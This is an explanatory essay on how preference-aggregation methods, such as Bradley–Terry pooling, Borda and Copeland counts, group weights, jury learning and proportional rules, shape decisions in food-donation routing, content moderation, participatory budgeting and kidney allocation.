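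The pattern is almost the same as in the five-voter example because, if every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their number of wins, which is the Borda count. When Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia drew random data for three options with consistent majorities, Bradley–Terry contradicted the majority ranking in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. The Borda count does so in exactly one case in six.

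Separability failed much less often, in about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets, but these failures would be hard to explain to the people involved. In the paper's example, two groups each prefer *a* to *c* by six answers to four. One group also prefers *c* to *b* by 100 to 1, and the other prefers *b* to *a* by 100 to 1. Each group's own model ranks *a* above *c*. When the data are combined, the two lopsided results imply the order *c*, *b*, *a*, so the combined model ranks *c* above *a*. The three researchers consider this sensible. They also suggest that their positive results might justify pooling in the food project, where it could make predictions more accurate.

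That suggestion now looks weaker, because the food project scores options by their features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies pooled models of this kind under the name *linear social choice*. It assumes that everyone, including the final model, ranks options by a weighted sum of features. Under that assumption, it proves that the usual ways of fitting the final model, including Bradley–Terry, can override even a unanimous preference.

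A formula that scores options by weighting their features can misorder two similar options even when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose everyone slightly prefers one pantry to another with almost the same features. The formula gives the two pantries nearly equal scores, so ordering them correctly improves the program's fit very little. Fitting the large disagreements about other options improves it much more, so the program keeps the weights that do this best, even if they put the wrong pantry slightly ahead. When each option has its own score, the program can correct the pair without affecting anything else.

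Ge and colleagues prove that if the ranking must follow one linear formula, every rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair will sometimes override a unanimous preference. They also found a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining option with the highest Copeland score that some linear formula could put there without overriding a unanimous preference.

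In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy asked how far a formula must depart from linearity to meet these requirements. Their simplest example has three options with the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear formula can rank them in ascending or descending order, but not in any of the other four orders.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each option's score, using the smallest corrections that satisfy the requirements. These corrections exist only for options already in the data, so a new option is scored by the linear part alone. A second version of the method improves the linear part, and on one set of real preferences it violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Nasipuri and colleagues also report a result by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) that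 more flexible formulas, with powers and products of features up to a fixed limit, still fail both requirements.

Keeping a separate model for each person avoids the worst of these failures. If every model ranks *x* above *y*, each gives *x* more Borda points, so *x* finishes ahead. Averaging the models' weights also puts *x* ahead, since an average of positive differences is positive. Pooling people's answers before fitting a model removes this guarantee.

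| Method | Does it always respect a unanimous preference? | Does it always respect consistent majorities? | Can removing a losing option change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count over separate models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copeland's method over separate models | Yes | Yes | Only if no option beats all the others |
| Average of everyone's weights | Yes | No | No |
| One linear model fitted to pooled answers | No | No | No |

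The first three rows concern the preferences that the models predict, which may differ from people's real preferences. Still, pooling is sometimes unavoidable. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that collectors of preference data often don't record who gave which answer, and may have only one answer from each person.

The food project has neither problem. Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because it is easy to explain. The dispatcher can see the average position each stakeholder group gave an organisation, and anyone who knows the groups' shares of the vote can work out the score from those positions. Running Copeland's method on the same predicted rankings would take almost no extra work. If the two methods usually recommend the same twelve organisations, the choice between them hardly matters. If they often differ, the designers could show participants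 some of the donations where the recommendations differ and ask which result they would defend.

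## Setting the weight of each group's vote

The food project gives each of its four stakeholder groups a *group weight*, which is a fixed share of all the votes. The participants chose these shares. A plain Borda count would instead give every voter's ranking equal weight.

Lee and colleagues first asked how much each group's vote should count at a one-hour workshop with five participants from across the four groups. They explained the Borda count without using the words "democratic" or "equal", which might have suggested an answer. They later asked the other participants the same question in interviews. All but one thought a group's weight should depend on its role. The table shows the averages of their proposals.

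| Group | Group weight | Models | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

The program treats the percentages as 100 votes and divides each group's votes evenly among its members. One employee's vote therefore has more weight than the votes of eight donors combined.

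Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the most weight, because the staff manage the operation and know the whole system best. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last. Recipients and volunteer drivers received similar weights. Participants reasoned that a donation is no use unless the recipient accepts it, and that drivers have experience with both donors and recipients.

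Fixed shares keep uneven recruitment from changing the balance between groups. Lee and colleagues are considering an open system that people could join at any time. If fifty more volunteers joined, the volunteers together would still have 19 votes. But each person's influence depends on how many others in their group took part. A volunteer has slightly more votes than a recipient, although participants gave recipients as a group the larger share. If the researchers had discarded the models of the four donors who left early, the other two would have 5.5 votes each.

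### A case that the weights decide

Suppose the charity has to choose between organisations A, B and C. The staff's models rank them A, B, C, the recipients' and donors' models rank them B, A, C, and the volunteers' models rank them C, A, B. With the study's weights, A gets 92 points from the staff (46 votes at two points each), 35 from recipients and donors, and 19 from volunteers.

| How the votes count | A | B | C |
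|---|---|---|---|
| The study's weights | 146 | 116 | 38 |
| One vote for each of the 23 models | 26 | 31 | 12 |
| 25 votes for each group | 125 | 125 | 50 |

The rankings are the same in every row, but A wins with the study's weights, B wins if every person counts equally, and the two tie if every group counts equally.

In Pittsburgh, the staff's models tended to put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on any other factor, while the other groups gave roughly equal weight to every factor except an organisation's size. Giving the staff 46% of the votes therefore makes travel time count for more than it would if each person had one vote.

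A group's weight can also be a poor guide to its power. If there are only two options and every group votes as a bloc, the staff win unless all three other groups vote against them, so donors, with 11% of the votes, have as much power as recipients, with 24%. The difference in weight matters more when there are many options to rank and when members of a group disagree.

### Grounds for giving some people more votes

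Participants justified the weights mainly by what each group knows. But running deliveries doesn't give anyone special authority on how to weigh poverty against distance, just as medical training doesn't settle how much a patient's children should count. The staff's knowledge also had gaps. They commonly assumed volunteers would put short drives first, but the volunteers' models ranged from one dominated by travel time to one that gave travel time and recipients' needs equal weight. The case for giving the staff extra votes would also be weaker if they explained the operation to everyone beforehand.

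Another argument is that the staff are responsible for making the system work, and a policy they consider unworkable may fail. This would justify giving them some influence, but a dispatcher already chooses among the twelve organisations the program recommends. The staff therefore influence each donation twice, through their models and through the dispatcher's choice.

If votes were weighted by people's stake in the result, the order would probably change. Recipient organisations and their clients depend on the food, whereas a donor loses little if a carload of bread goes to one pantry instead of another. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that people may deserve different consideration if a system affects them to different degrees. Voting theorists often require *anonymity*, which means that a voting rule must ignore who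 cast each vote and would therefore exclude group weights.

Even within one group, weighting votes by number of clients can favour different members than weighting them by need. Participant R5 works at a pantry that serves 500 clients a month from a neighbourhood with a 5% poverty rate. R3's pantry serves 200 clients, and the poverty rate is 53%. Each participant has three votes. Splitting the recipients' 24 votes by number of clients would give R5 about ten and R3 about four. Splitting them by number of clients multiplied by the local poverty rate, a rough measure of need, would give R5 three and R3 nearly 13. The animal shelter has no human clients, so it would have no votes either way.

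### Letting the voters set the weights

Asking participants to set the weights is somewhat circular, because somebody must first decide whom to ask and how much each answer counts. Lee and colleagues averaged the answers, so every participant had an equal say in setting the weights, even though the resulting weights were unequal. Only two of the 15 people who completed all the sessions were donors, and the food pantries' clients, who had no models, had no say in the weights either.

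Self-interest doesn't explain the result. There are only three employees, so at least ten of the 13 people who gave the staff the most weight came from other groups. Deference may explain some of it. The participants had all come forward to help the charity, and at the workshop they discussed the staff's weight with an employee present. The workshop handout also showed each group's average model, so participants could give a group more weight because they liked its priorities. They would then influence the policy twice, through their own models and through the weights.

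Designers could reduce these problems by asking about weights before showing anyone the models. They could also recalculate the averages without the weight each group proposed for itself, to see how much the result depends on self-interest. Medians would be harder to manipulate than averages, because someone who wants the staff to have 60% can raise the average by answering 100%, but usually can't change the median this way. If the four medians didn't add up to 100%, the designers would have to rescale them.

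Bachmann and colleagues think the weights should be decided democratically, for instance by a council that deliberates with advice from experts. They warn that technical arguments may otherwise override what people want. Someone still has to choose the council, but drawing its members by lot would at least prevent the charity from picking people who agree with it.

### Letting the operator choose a jury

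*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs the system choose the voters. The researchers worked on software that detects toxic comments on social media. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. With the ratings reduced to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard program learns a single answer for each comment, which usually reflects the largest group's view.

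Gordon and colleagues instead trained a program to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The operator describes a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and uses the median jury's verdict.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed 14% of the program's decisions. The original data also gave groups different weights, with 74% of the influence going to White raters, although nobody had chosen those weights. Similarly, giving each model in Pittsburgh one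 vote would give recipients 35% of the total just because eight of them took part.

Giving a group seats on the jury does little for it if the model predicts its members' votes badly. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the standard program's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Predicting each rater's scores individually reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

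The operator can also change the jury to suit the comment, for instance by adding women when the subject is women's rights. Another tool finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. A similar tool would be useful for group weights. In the example with organisations A, B and C, the staff have 46% of the votes, but A would win as long as the staff had more than 23% and the other groups split the rest in their current proportions. A dispatcher who saw this threshold would know that A's win does not depend on the staff's exact weight.

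An operator could also use such a tool to find a jury that gives the answer the operator wants. Gordon and colleagues argue that their method is real progress when someone well-intentioned uses it. In their example, the operator invites members of the community to agree on the jury, but the software doesn't require this. The raters also have no say in how often juries include their models.

### Should the operator have a vote?

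In Pittsburgh, the operator's own employees have the largest share of the vote. Lee and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the staff see the whole operation and that the charity's mission overlaps with the other groups' goals. By contrast, Bachmann and colleagues' mathematical model of collective control does not count the organisation that controls an AI system as a stakeholder, because it already has other ways to influence the system and ultimately decides what the system will be.

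They assume this in their model, mainly with companies in mind. The assumption fits a small charity less well, because the algorithm also affects its employees' daily work. A dispatcher who has to find drivers for a hundred donations has a personal stake in the policy. But that stake would justify weighting the employees' votes by how much the policy affects them, whereas the participants gave the staff 46% for knowing and managing the operation.

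Without the staff's votes, the recipients' share would rise to 44%, the volunteers' to 35% and the donors' to 20%. In the example, B would win with 70 points to A's 54 and C's 38. The dispatcher could still send the food to A, but would be knowingly overruling the other groups. With the staff's votes included, A instead appears at the top of the list as the collective choice. Since the program already displays how each group ranked an organisation, the charity could show the staff's ranking beside the result without counting it.

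### The group that loses every vote

A group with a fair share of the votes can still lose every time. If 70% of the voters prefer nearby organisations and 30% prefer poor ones, the 30% will lose every two-way contest on which the groups disagree. Each loss may be minor, but the losses add up over thousands of donations.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* studies this problem in the system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for self-driving cars, which averages everyone's feature weights into one model. The paper supposes that there are two groups and that everyone within a group has the same weights. It pictures each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is θ, and the options vary equally in every direction, the groups disagree on θ/180° of all pairs of options. When they do, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputes, where φ is the angle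 between the averaged arrow and the majority's. For a minority that makes up a share α of the population,

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

The table applies this to a minority of 30%.

| Share of all cases in dispute | Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 60° | 28% |
| Half | 90° | 26% |
| Two thirds | 120° | 21% |
| Five sixths | 150° | 13% |

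The minority wins less than its 30% share of the disputes even though everyone is honest, and that share shrinks as the groups disagree more. When the groups' weights point in opposite directions, they partly cancel out, and the remainder favors the majority. If the groups disagree about everything, the minority never wins.

If people can misreport their weights, the majority can do even better. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its true view. The paper proves that in any stable outcome, where neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes no stable outcome exists. With a minority of 30%, there is none once the angle between the groups reaches about 155°. People within a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and which way the average points.

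Pairwise comparisons make it hard to exaggerate precisely, so the result about honest groups is more worrying for a charity. The paper assumes more uniform groups than real ones, but only to make the effect of averaging clear.

Letting separate models vote does not solve the problem, and when there are only two options it makes matters worse for the minority, which then loses every dispute. The Borda count can find a compromise that both groups rank fairly high if there are hundreds of options. This seems to happen in Pittsburgh, where the twelve recommendations often did not include any group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well, and they would be easy to add to the dispatcher's list.

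The paper also considers drawing one person at random for each decision and following that person's preferences. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of the disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else, especially when the decision is important. Chance matters less for food donations because they are small and frequent. With 100 donations a day and the study's weights, a donor's model would choose the recipient about 11 times a day. But each donation would still go to one person's favourite organisation, even if everyone else ranked it near the bottom.

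### Sharing decisions out over time

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) look for a less random way to give minorities their share. They assume that each voter approves of some of the options in every decision. If the most popular option always wins, a group of 51% that always agrees gets its way every time. They instead require that if α% of the voters can agree on an option in every decision, those voters must be satisfied with at least α% of the results. A group that can agree in only half of the decisions is entitled to half as much.

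They consider two meanings of "satisfied". In the weaker one, at least one member of the group must approve of each of those results, but it can be a different member each time. In the stronger one, a single member must approve of α% of all the results.

One rule that meets the weaker requirement is *Sequential Phragmén*, based on an idea that the mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén published in 1894. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the winning option's supporters share. Each voter's load adds up over successive decisions, and the winner is the option that keeps the highest total among its supporters as low as possible. The table shows the results when seven voters always want a nearby organisation and three always want a poorer one.

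| Decision | Total per supporter if the nearby one wins | Total per supporter if the poorer one wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | Nearby |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Nearby |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | Poorer |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | Nearby |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | Nearby |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Poorer |

After ten decisions, the majority has won seven times and the minority three times. The rule needs no information about future decisions, so it could handle donations as they come in. Chandak and colleagues also study two rules that meet the stronger requirement for groups that always agree. The Method of Equal Shares requires the total number of decisions in advance, and Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's preferences about all of them.

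To test the rules in a virtual democracy, researchers fitted a separate model to each of 197 countries' Moral Machine answers. In each of 100 decisions, every country's model voted for its favourite among 100 options. For comparison, the researchers also trained a single model on 100 answers from every country. Training on equal amounts of data from each country did not produce a proportional compromise, as the combined model chose the option with the most votes 84% of the time. The five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly, and the countries near the bottom in satisfaction approved of more decisions.

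The researchers chose options on which the countries disagreed strongly, because countries mostly agree about randomly generated ones. Proportional rules would therefore change fewer decisions in ordinary use than in the test. Each voter was also a whole country, so the test provides no evidence about minorities within countries.

Proportionality need not reduce the majority's satisfaction much. When applied to voting records from American elections in 15 counties, Proportional Approval Voting made voters' satisfaction more equal than the method actually used, which elects the most popular candidates, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

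A charity could use such a rule by treating each model's twelve favourite organisations as the ones it approves of. But a proportional rule doesn't determine how large each group's share should be. With the study's weights, the staff would be entitled to 46% of the donations if their models agreed. Groups whose members disagree are entitled to less, which could reduce the volunteers' share because their models varied widely. The basic rule also counts a tray of sandwiches and a carload of meat as one decision each, although Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance. No proportional rule can prevent all strategic voting. A voter may gain by not supporting an option that will win anyway, because this keeps their running total lower for the next decision.

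### Splitting a budget in Winterthur

*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a committee of 38 residents of the Swiss city of Winterthur who distributed a cultural foundation's money in 2025, using a proportional method to share power between individuals and groups. The organisers had invited 250 residents drawn by lot and paid each committee member CHF 500. The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals, for a total of CHF 378,901. Members cast their own votes, without preference models.

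The members first agreed on eight aims, such as helping newcomers to the arts, and weighted them by distributing points. Curiosity and learning received the most weight (19%) and tradition and history the least (6%). They also decided how much of the budget small groups should control on behalf of these aims, with the rest following individual votes. Their proposals for the groups' share ranged from 20% to 80%, with an average of 49.5% and a median of 50%, so they settled on half.

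Each member then controlled roughly CHF 5,000 of virtual money, and the group discussing curiosity and learning controlled about CHF 36,000. A project received funding only if its supporters' virtual money could cover its cost. Seventeen individuals and some of the groups supported a puppet theatre's cycling tour, which cost CHF 14,893, but neither the individuals nor the groups could have paid for it without the other. Afterwards, the members could see receipts showing who had paid for what.

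Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to help choose the projects. On average, the respondents thought groups should control 48.4% of the budget. Those who felt that one side had had more influence did not want a clearly different split. However, one member felt that individual voices had been somewhat lost.

Agreement was probably easier in Winterthur than it would be among the charity's stakeholders. Every member voted as an individual and took part in two groups, so nobody belonged to a side that would gain from a different split. Half is also an obvious compromise between proposals ranging from 20% to 80%, and the members had already used that split when they answered the survey. Yang and Scheurer doubt whether the method still counts as proportional, because some aims had much more money than others.

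The members also changed their votes in response to the groups' decisions. They were more likely to support projects that many groups had backed, but less likely to support a project that already had more group support than its early ratings suggested. One member said they had ruled out every project with a very high group vote to save their points for other projects. The models in Pittsburgh cannot adjust in this way within a single vote, because each ranks the organisations without access to the other models' rankings. Its only information about who has already received food comes from the records of past donations.

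## Turning pooled judgments into kidney exchange priorities

The Pittsburgh program ranks recipients for one donation at a time, so every participant's model can vote on the ranking. A kidney exchange must choose a whole set of swaps at once, and its software needs a single number for each patient. Freedman and colleagues produced these numbers by pooling the answers of 289 people rather than modeling each person separately.

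### Eight patients and 28 questions

The patients differed in age, drinking and general health, the three features that ranked highest in the first survey. Each feature had two values, which gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of the 289 Mechanical Turk workers saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient should receive the one available kidney. Half of them saw the two patients in the opposite positions on the screen, in case position affected the choice. The task took seven minutes on average and paid a dollar.

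Before diagnosis, light drinkers in the table had one drink a month and heavy drinkers had five a day. "Cancer" means skin cancer in remission.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
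| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Age counted most, and heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer did. But a 70-year-old with neither problem was preferred more often than a 30-year-old with both.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model. If *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the scores of two patients, the chance that a randomly chosen respondent picks the first is

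P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

When the 70-year-old with neither problem is compared with the 30-year-old with both, this gives 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), or about 66%. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

They fitted the model in two ways. The first, which produced the scores in the table, treats each of the eight patients as a separate option. The second builds each score from the patient's features, so that being 70 multiplies it by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. (The paper's table seems to print six of these second scores beside the wrong patients. They multiply correctly only if the column is read in the order of the patients' ID numbers.) With that correction, both versions rank the patients in the same order. The simulations used the first version. A real exchange would need the second or something like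 it, because nobody could compare every possible pair of patients across the full range of ages and illnesses.

### The most transplants first

The matching has two stages. The program first ignores the scores and finds *Q*, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then solves the problem again with the scores included:

maximise the sum of the chosen patients' scores, with at least *Q* patients chosen.

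Suppose four pairs are in the pool.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

Pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a loop in which each donor gives to the next patient, and pairs 1 and 4 can swap. Pair 1 can take part only once, so the exchange has to choose between three transplants and two. The program always chooses three, even if the patient in pair 4 has the highest score and those in pairs 2 and 3 have the lowest. The scores matter only when two sets of transplants are equally large, as when two type B patients with type A donors compete to swap with the same pair.

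Freedman and colleagues did not let priority outweigh the number of transplants because they had only asked respondents to choose between one patient and another. The scores therefore cannot show how many patients of one kind should count as much as one patient of another. If the scores were added up without the first stage, one healthy 30-year-old light drinker would come ahead of 14 healthy 70-year-old light drinkers, or about 360 patients with the lowest score. No respondent endorsed such a trade-off. The lowest score, 0.003, means that people almost never choose that patient over the one with the highest score, but they might choose this way even if they thought the two lives nearly equal in value.

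Working exchanges do not always separate the number of transplants from patient priorities in this way. They typically maximise the total weight of the transplants, so a large enough weight on one transplant can count for more than treating an extra patient. In the American exchange the paper describes, the weights already depended on factors such as which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had once donated an organ. A proposed revision would add the antibodies that make a patient hard to match and whether an earlier swap had fallen through.

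The researchers made a moral choice by putting the number of transplants first. Some respondents might have accepted one transplant fewer to help a patient who had little chance of another match. But the rule is a sensible limit on the survey's influence, because even if the survey measured people's views badly, the priorities could never reduce the number of matches below the maximum possible that day.

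### What the priorities changed

To find out what the tie-breaking would do over time, the researchers simulated an exchange that runs every day. Some pairs join the pool each day and others leave. The program chooses a set of swaps, and each match then has a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail when a late test reveals a medical problem or a surgeon turns down the organ. The researchers modeled the pool on the American exchange where they had data on it, and otherwise on the general population. They ran each version of the program 20 times over five simulated years.

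The ordinary program, which breaks ties arbitrarily, and the prioritising program each matched about 62% of all pairs. The two-stage rule did not guarantee equal totals, because matching some patients now changes who is left to match later. The ordinary program matched about 62% of every kind of patient, whereas with priorities the highest-scoring patients were matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Compared with the ordinary program, match rates rose for the three highest-scoring groups and fell for the three lowest.

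So although the scores only break ties, they greatly affect some people's chances of a match. Nearly all of this effect is on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. A type O patient can accept only a type O kidney, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with either problem compete for few opportunities, so some usually go unmatched, and the scores determine which. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate under both programs.

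A 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type would therefore hardly notice the policy, while one with type O blood could lose much of their chance of a match. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether this counts for or against setting priorities. The result is at least awkward, because a judgment about age and drinking mostly harms people who were already unlucky in their blood type, which nobody thinks should count against them. The researchers expect the same pattern in a real exchange and with other priorities, because it comes from the shortage of compatible donors and not from any particular ranking.

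They also tested whether the size of the scores mattered. They replaced 1.000, 0.236, 0.103 and so on with eight nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. In principle this can reverse a decision. Suppose the program can match either the highest- and lowest-scoring patients or the second and third. The first set has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second set does under the nearly equal ones, 1.997 to 1.993. The simulated results barely changed, though, probably because most ties are between one patient and another. Other sets of numbers in the same order made just as little difference.

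This makes the statistics less worrying, because a designer does not have to defend the claim that one patient is worth four times as much as another. It also means that the order alone decides ties. The young heavy drinker and the older light drinker are only seven percentage points apart in the survey, but whichever ranks higher wins every tie between them.

### What pooling leaves out

Because every respondent judged every pair of patients, the fitted scores rank the patients exactly as a Borda count would. The study therefore resembles a single election in which 289 people voted on eight types of patient and the exchange used the result from then on.

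For this small problem, keeping a separate model for each respondent might have led to much the same matches. Pooling mainly hides who disagreed with whom, so nobody can tell whether 66% of respondents consistently prefer the older light drinker to the younger patient with both problems or whether every respondent wavers. The pooled scores also can't be reweighted between groups. Suppose ten patients and 90 hospital workers answer a question, and nine patients but only 36 hospital workers choose the older candidate. The older candidate's pooled share is 45%, so the younger candidate ranks higher. If the two groups counted equally, the older candidate's share would be 65%.

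Pooling also gave no weight to people who would rather toss a coin, because Freedman and colleagues' survey made every respondent choose a patient. When McElfresh and colleagues later offered a coin toss as an answer, many people chose it. The ordinary program is already close to a lottery, since it gives every kind of patient about the same chance. Respondents who favoured a lottery therefore helped to replace those similar chances with a ranking.

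The optimiser needs one number for each patient, but designers can get it without pooling the answers first. They could fit a model for each respondent, use each model to rank the patients in the pool, and give every patient their average number of Borda points. This average would replace the fitted score in the second stage. The designers could then weight groups as the participants in Pittsburgh did, and show how each group had ranked a patient who lost a tie. Freedman and colleagues mention the possibility of letting models of individuals vote, but they did not build such a system.

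### Should age or drinking count?

Many people would object to these priorities even if a survey accurately measured support for them. The argument for considering age is that a younger patient can usually expect to live longer with the kidney. But a 70-year-old needs the transplant just as much and may think it unfair to lose it because of their age.

Using patients' drinking to set priorities is harder to defend. The survey described what patients drank before their diagnosis, because people who go on drinking afterwards cannot stay on the waiting list. Respondents may have been guessing at how well a heavy drinker would look after a new kidney, or they may have been assigning blame, and their answers don't show which. If they were assigning blame, its fairness depends largely on whether the patient could have stopped, and the paper calls drinking only "potentially" controllable.

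Freedman and colleagues reply that the study is a proof of concept, not a recommendation. They claim to have shown that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to collecting moral judgments, modelling them and giving them to the optimiser. This is a fair answer to the charge that they want to give drinkers the lowest priority, but it doesn't settle whether popular support is enough to make a feature acceptable. They tested whether more people thought a feature should count than thought it shouldn't. Drinking passed easily, and under such a test a patient who finds the question degrading has no veto.

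The test excluded race, which the researchers give as a reason to let people choose the features before a program learns from their decisions. They recommend this approach for ethical decisions in general and contrast it with two others. One is to program an ethical theory into the computer, but ethicists do not agree on a theory, and a rule as simple as "minimise harm" is vague and could lead to disaster. The other is to have a program learn from examples alone, but then it may pick up people's prejudices and nobody can check its reasons. In the kidney study, people name the relevant facts and the program learns only how much each one counts, so anyone can see what a decision was based on.

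The researchers say this combination suits narrow problems in which it is clear which facts are relevant. Kidney allocation is narrow, but the argument over drinking suggests that it is not entirely clear which facts are relevant. The method also can't remove subtler forms of bias, or make people's judgments consistent with each other or from one day to the next. These problems matter less if the scores only advise a committee, which can reject a feature that most people accept. The American transplant network chose that arrangement when it ran its own comparisons.

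### How the American network asked for priorities

The network's exercise concerned kidneys from deceased donors, not exchanges, and was part of a plan called *continuous distribution*. The existing rules sort patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. The new plan would give each patient points for every relevant attribute and rank patients by their totals. Weimer, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists five goals the score must balance: treating the sickest first, long survival after the transplant, fair chances for patients who are biologically hard to match, access for groups such as children and former living donors, and efficient placement.

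To find out how much each attribute should count, the network invited anyone interested to compare the attributes two at a time between January and March 2022. According to Larkin, 431 people took part. The eight attributes made 28 pairs, the same number as in Freedman and colleagues' survey. But each option had only one distinguishing feature, such as "a very nearby candidate", and participants also rated how strongly they preferred their choice, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). This method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, converts the ratings into a weight for each attribute.

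Participants ranked medical urgency first and living near the donor's hospital last. Medical urgency in this exercise meant that a patient could no longer have dialysis, the treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. Participants were split on whether children or former living donors should have higher priority. They preferred a patient likely to live long with the kidney to one who had been waiting for 10 to 15 years, although waiting time is the main factor in the existing system.

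Their comments show that people with experience of transplants also consider blame. One wanted to know whether a patient's behaviour had contributed to the medical emergency. Another thought that a patient who had become hard to match by not following treatment should get less credit for being hard to match. Others rejected the form of the question. Several gave an answer that a pairwise comparison doesn't allow, which was to offer the kidney to the former living donor first and ask whether they would wait for the next one so that a sicker patient could have it.

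The network averaged the answers within each group of participants, but never settled on one way to combine the groups. Larkin presents three sets of weights. The first counts every participant equally, and Larkin warns that it leans towards the views of transplant hospital professionals, who made up 65% of the total. The second corrects this by giving six groups equal weight, but it gives people in small groups far more influence. Members of the general public made up only 1% of participants, or roughly four people, so each of them counted for as much as about 70 hospital professionals. The third set comes from the kidney committee's members. According to OPTN's minutes, staff had told the committee in January 2022 that their colleagues working on lungs generally preferred seeing the differences between groups to seeing a single weighted average.

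The committee did not have to adopt any of these weights. The network described the exercise as a way to help the committees decide how to rank the attributes, and Larkin stresses that it was not an opinion poll. The committee was to consider the results alongside its own priorities and federal law, then choose which sets of weights to test in simulations. This let the committee limit the public's influence on the policy, but it also let the committee discard a popular priority that was illegal or unfair, which a program that simply applied the votes could not do.

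### Why the kidney weights are not in use

As the project went on, the committee came to rely on simulation for much of the work of choosing weights. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The committee could then compare the results of thousands of policies and search for good compromises on an interactive website. This is a different way to consult people's values. Someone who says that waiting time deserves a certain weight may not know how that weight would affect children's chances, but a committee can see the effect in simulated results. The committee members, not the 431 participants, looked at these results.

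By early 2025 the committee had also turned to practical problems. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) covers unused kidneys, a faster route for hard-to-place ones, and *allocation out of sequence*, in which an organ does not go to patients in the order of the list. From July 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, stopped all new work on continuous distribution until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA argued in *Modernization in Action* that the problem affects every type of organ and that the known faults in existing policy should be reviewed before anyone writes a new one.

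At the kidney committee's meeting that month, one member objected that the two efforts could run in parallel and that the new system would ease many of the problems behind the pause (OPTN, 2025). The chair said the project had been shelved for now, but the committee could still pursue parts of it separately. In November the committee was working on patient education and removing an outdated screening tool, and OPTN still listed continuous distribution as paused. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed in January that the pause would last until the network had corrected the problem. A draft procedure for hard-to-place kidneys was then under review. The agency's August 2026 update announced neither a new scoring system for kidneys nor an end to the pause, and the weights from the exercise had not become policy more than four years after it took place.

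The network has used such a score for lungs since 2023, when it introduced continuous distribution. Out-of-sequence allocations then increased, according to HRSA (2026). In November 2025, the network's board changed the lung policy by emergency action after a directive from HRSA. Under the network's rules, the public could comment only afterwards, within six months, according to OPTN (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) raised concerns about how the lung committee's unanimous recommendations had been considered. It also complained that patients had no date for the changes and could not tell how their scores would be affected.

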